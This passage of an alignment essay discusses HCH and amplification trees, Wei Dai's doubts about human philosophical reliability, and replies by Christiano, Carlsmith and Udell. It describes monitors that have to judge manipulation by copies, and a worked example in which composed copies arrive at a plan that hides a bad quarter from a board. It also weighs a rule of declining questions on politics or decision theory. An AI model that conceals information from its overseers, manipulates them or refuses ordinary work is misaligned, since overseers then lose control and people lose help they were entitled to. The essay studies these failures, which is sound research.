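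He also suggests a more modest role for such a process, in which a person treats its results as advice from a wise but increasingly strange adviser and decides how far to follow it. One of his readers added that this decision should depend on how settled the person's values already are. Someone with no firm view on population ethics has little to lose by deferring to a long process of reflection, but someone with strong convictions could lose something they care about to a partly arbitrary outcome.

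### How reliable human philosophy is

Wei Dai's doubts don't depend on any view about what makes values authoritative. In the discussion of *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's 2023 announcement of a plan to align systems much more capable than people, he asked why anyone should want an AI to approximate HCH when human reasoning is so unreliable. He mentioned widespread overconfidence about morality, and the fact that most professional decision theorists are "two-boxers". In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind an open box containing a thousand dollars. Two-boxers take both boxes because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one, but people who leave the open box usually end up much richer.

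Dai asked Christiano to imagine how a future historian would explain why HCH was a good target despite the unreliability of human reasoning. His example of a reasoning mistake, two-boxing on Newcomb's problem, is weaker than he suggests, since two-boxers have serious arguments and there is no agreed way to check whether they are wrong. But the disagreement is enough for his purpose. Experts have argued about the problem for half a century without converging, and a tree of copies of one expert would probably return that expert's answer with more supporting detail.

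Christiano has partly conceded the larger point. In the same discussion he wrote that OpenAI's approach depended on whether a team of weaker agents can catch a stronger one doing something harmful, not on HCH being good. He also thought that neither debate nor iterated amplification was likely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress. Earlier, in his exchange with Dai, he had said that a helpful AI might admit ignorance or hand a question to some other process. He accepted that moral progress might then lag behind other kinds, because people couldn't automate it.

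Dai answered that knowing when to admit ignorance also takes philosophical skill. A Hugh who is sure that adding happy people is good won't report that he is ignorant about it. Dai calls this skill metaphilosophical competence, an understanding of how to do philosophy well. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses whether people need this understanding before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

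In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*, Dai argues that philosophers have not solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about the nature of values. He thinks this uncertainty conflicts with being completely aligned with anyone. If Dai is right, a good exemplar in an amplification tree should doubt whether his own considered judgment is the right thing for the tree to compute. He might spend his day on that question instead of the one he received, and it would be hard to call that a mistake.

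Other people accept that the problem is real but dispute how urgent it is. One reply to Dai's 2019 *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* was that it gives a reason to work harder on philosophy, because the world could otherwise lose a great deal of value, but doesn't show that a pretty good future is out of reach without it. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith agrees that ethics is harder to check than almost anything else, since it never provides empirical feedback and even a consensus among philosophers isn't evidence the way an experiment is. He also thinks there may be no objectively right way to extend moral concepts to new cases, in which case people will want AIs to follow people's own particular way of doing it. But he argues that people need to take the next few steps well and avoid mistakes that can't be undone, and that they can do this without settling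 these questions now or knowing how they will eventually be settled.

Carlsmith makes an important exception for manipulation. Even a modest AI has to avoid manipulating the people it helps, and as AIs grow more capable, they will influence people in ways that no existing rule clearly covers. Deciding which of these count as manipulation takes philosophical judgment. The monitors in a tree face the same problem. When a copy sends up a moving description of the 49 million people who would never exist, a monitor has to decide whether it is manipulation or a fair reminder of what is at stake. A wrong decision could let through influence that would stop anyone from noticing later mistakes.

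### Harmful advice from innocent questions

A tree can also give bad moral advice even when every copy answers his own question well. For example, one copy might describe the board's values, another might work out what is best according to those values, and the resulting plan might hide a bad quarter from the board. This is a kind of accidental optimization, since no copy intends to pursue a goal at the board's expense.

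Suppose the tree assigns an 80% chance that the board cares about total welfare and a 20% chance that it cares about average welfare. Each plan's score is its total welfare in millions if the board cares about the total, and its average welfare if the board cares about the average, though putting the two on one scale is disputed. Asking the board first lowers the score by 5 points.

| Plan | Board cares about the total | Board cares about the average | Expected score |
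|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend Small now | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Recommend Huge now | 150 | 3 | 120.6 |
| Ask, then recommend | 145 | 75 | 131 |

A copy who sees the whole table asks the board. But if one copy reports "The board wants the most total welfare" and a second copy takes that as fact, the second copy sees only the first column of scores. Asking now looks like a waste of 5 points. If the board might say no, asking looks even worse, and a plan that keeps the board from objecting starts to look attractive, even though neither copy has done anything wrong by his own standards.

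Christiano didn't think better information would fix this. One reader suggested that the problem arises only when the second copy has a more accurate picture of the user than the first. Christiano replied that asking what is best by a set of values would never reliably leave the user in control, even with a very good picture of those values and only a mild search for the best plan. Dai wondered whether Christiano's preferred wording, which presents the description as a best guess, just meant including uncertainty in it. Christiano said the copies also have to remember whose values the description is about. A copy who notices he is planning to stop a meddlesome board from interfering should recognise that the plan has gone wrong.

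This seems right, but the other repairs do little to support it. A vote doesn't help, since every copy who receives the bad question will answer it the same way. Short messages make the problem worse, because "What is best for total welfare?" takes six words, while "What should the board do if our best guess is that it values total welfare?" takes fifteen, more than a node in the safest kind of tree can read. Monitors could catch the bad question if they knew what to look for, but Christiano admitted he couldn't yet say exactly what the person in the tree should do instead.

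### Declining to answer

David Udell's rulebook would avoid most of this by having Hugh decline some questions. Besides banning unconstrained searches, Udell suggested that Hugh might reply that he can't safely answer questions about politics or decision theory, the study of rational choice. Udell was worried about ideological arguments in politics and credible threats in decision theory. Hugh would presumably decline the question about Small and Huge too.

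Dai objected that moral and social progress are unavoidably political, so a tree that followed this rule would speed up science and technology but not ethics. He was already worried that people's power was growing faster than their wisdom. He also pointed out that outsiders can raise some of these questions. People might have to solve a decision theory problem posed by a rival or possible partner without help from their most capable adviser.

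Udell largely accepted the first point. He thought people reason hopelessly badly about politics, so a first system should stick to the kinds of research people are good at and help build a better system, which could take on politics later. Decision theory worried him more, because the first system might need some of it to help build the second. He hoped its copies could work on the necessary parts and avoid the most dangerous ones, as careful people have done, but he called this answer inadequate.

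For a tree that designs safer software, Udell's rule is a sensible trade-off. But Christiano described HCH partly to define what a person would conclude about values, and for that purpose the rule excludes the questions the tree was meant to answer. It also only postpones them, because whoever designs the second system has to decide what it should value or whom it should obey.

The rule would also be hard to confine, because moral subquestions turn up in the middle of practical questions, as they did for the charity. If 1% of subquestions fall under the rule, a tree of 111 nodes has about a 67% chance of meeting at least one. If a single refusal stops the whole tree, most trees of that size won't finish. If the person at the node above carries on without the answer, he has to assume something in its place, such as that later lives count equally, which settles the moral question without anyone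 thinking about it.

A narrower rule might work better. Hugh could decline to give a verdict on Small and Huge but report the three claims, the feeling that conflicts with them, and what follows from giving up each one. The board would then knowingly make the choice itself. This would keep most of the help that Dai wanted and make it less likely that a gripping argument would settle the matter without the board noticing. Hugh would still influence the choice through what he includes and what he puts first. If Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results carry over to board members, half should read about the feeling before the three claims, and half should read the claims first.
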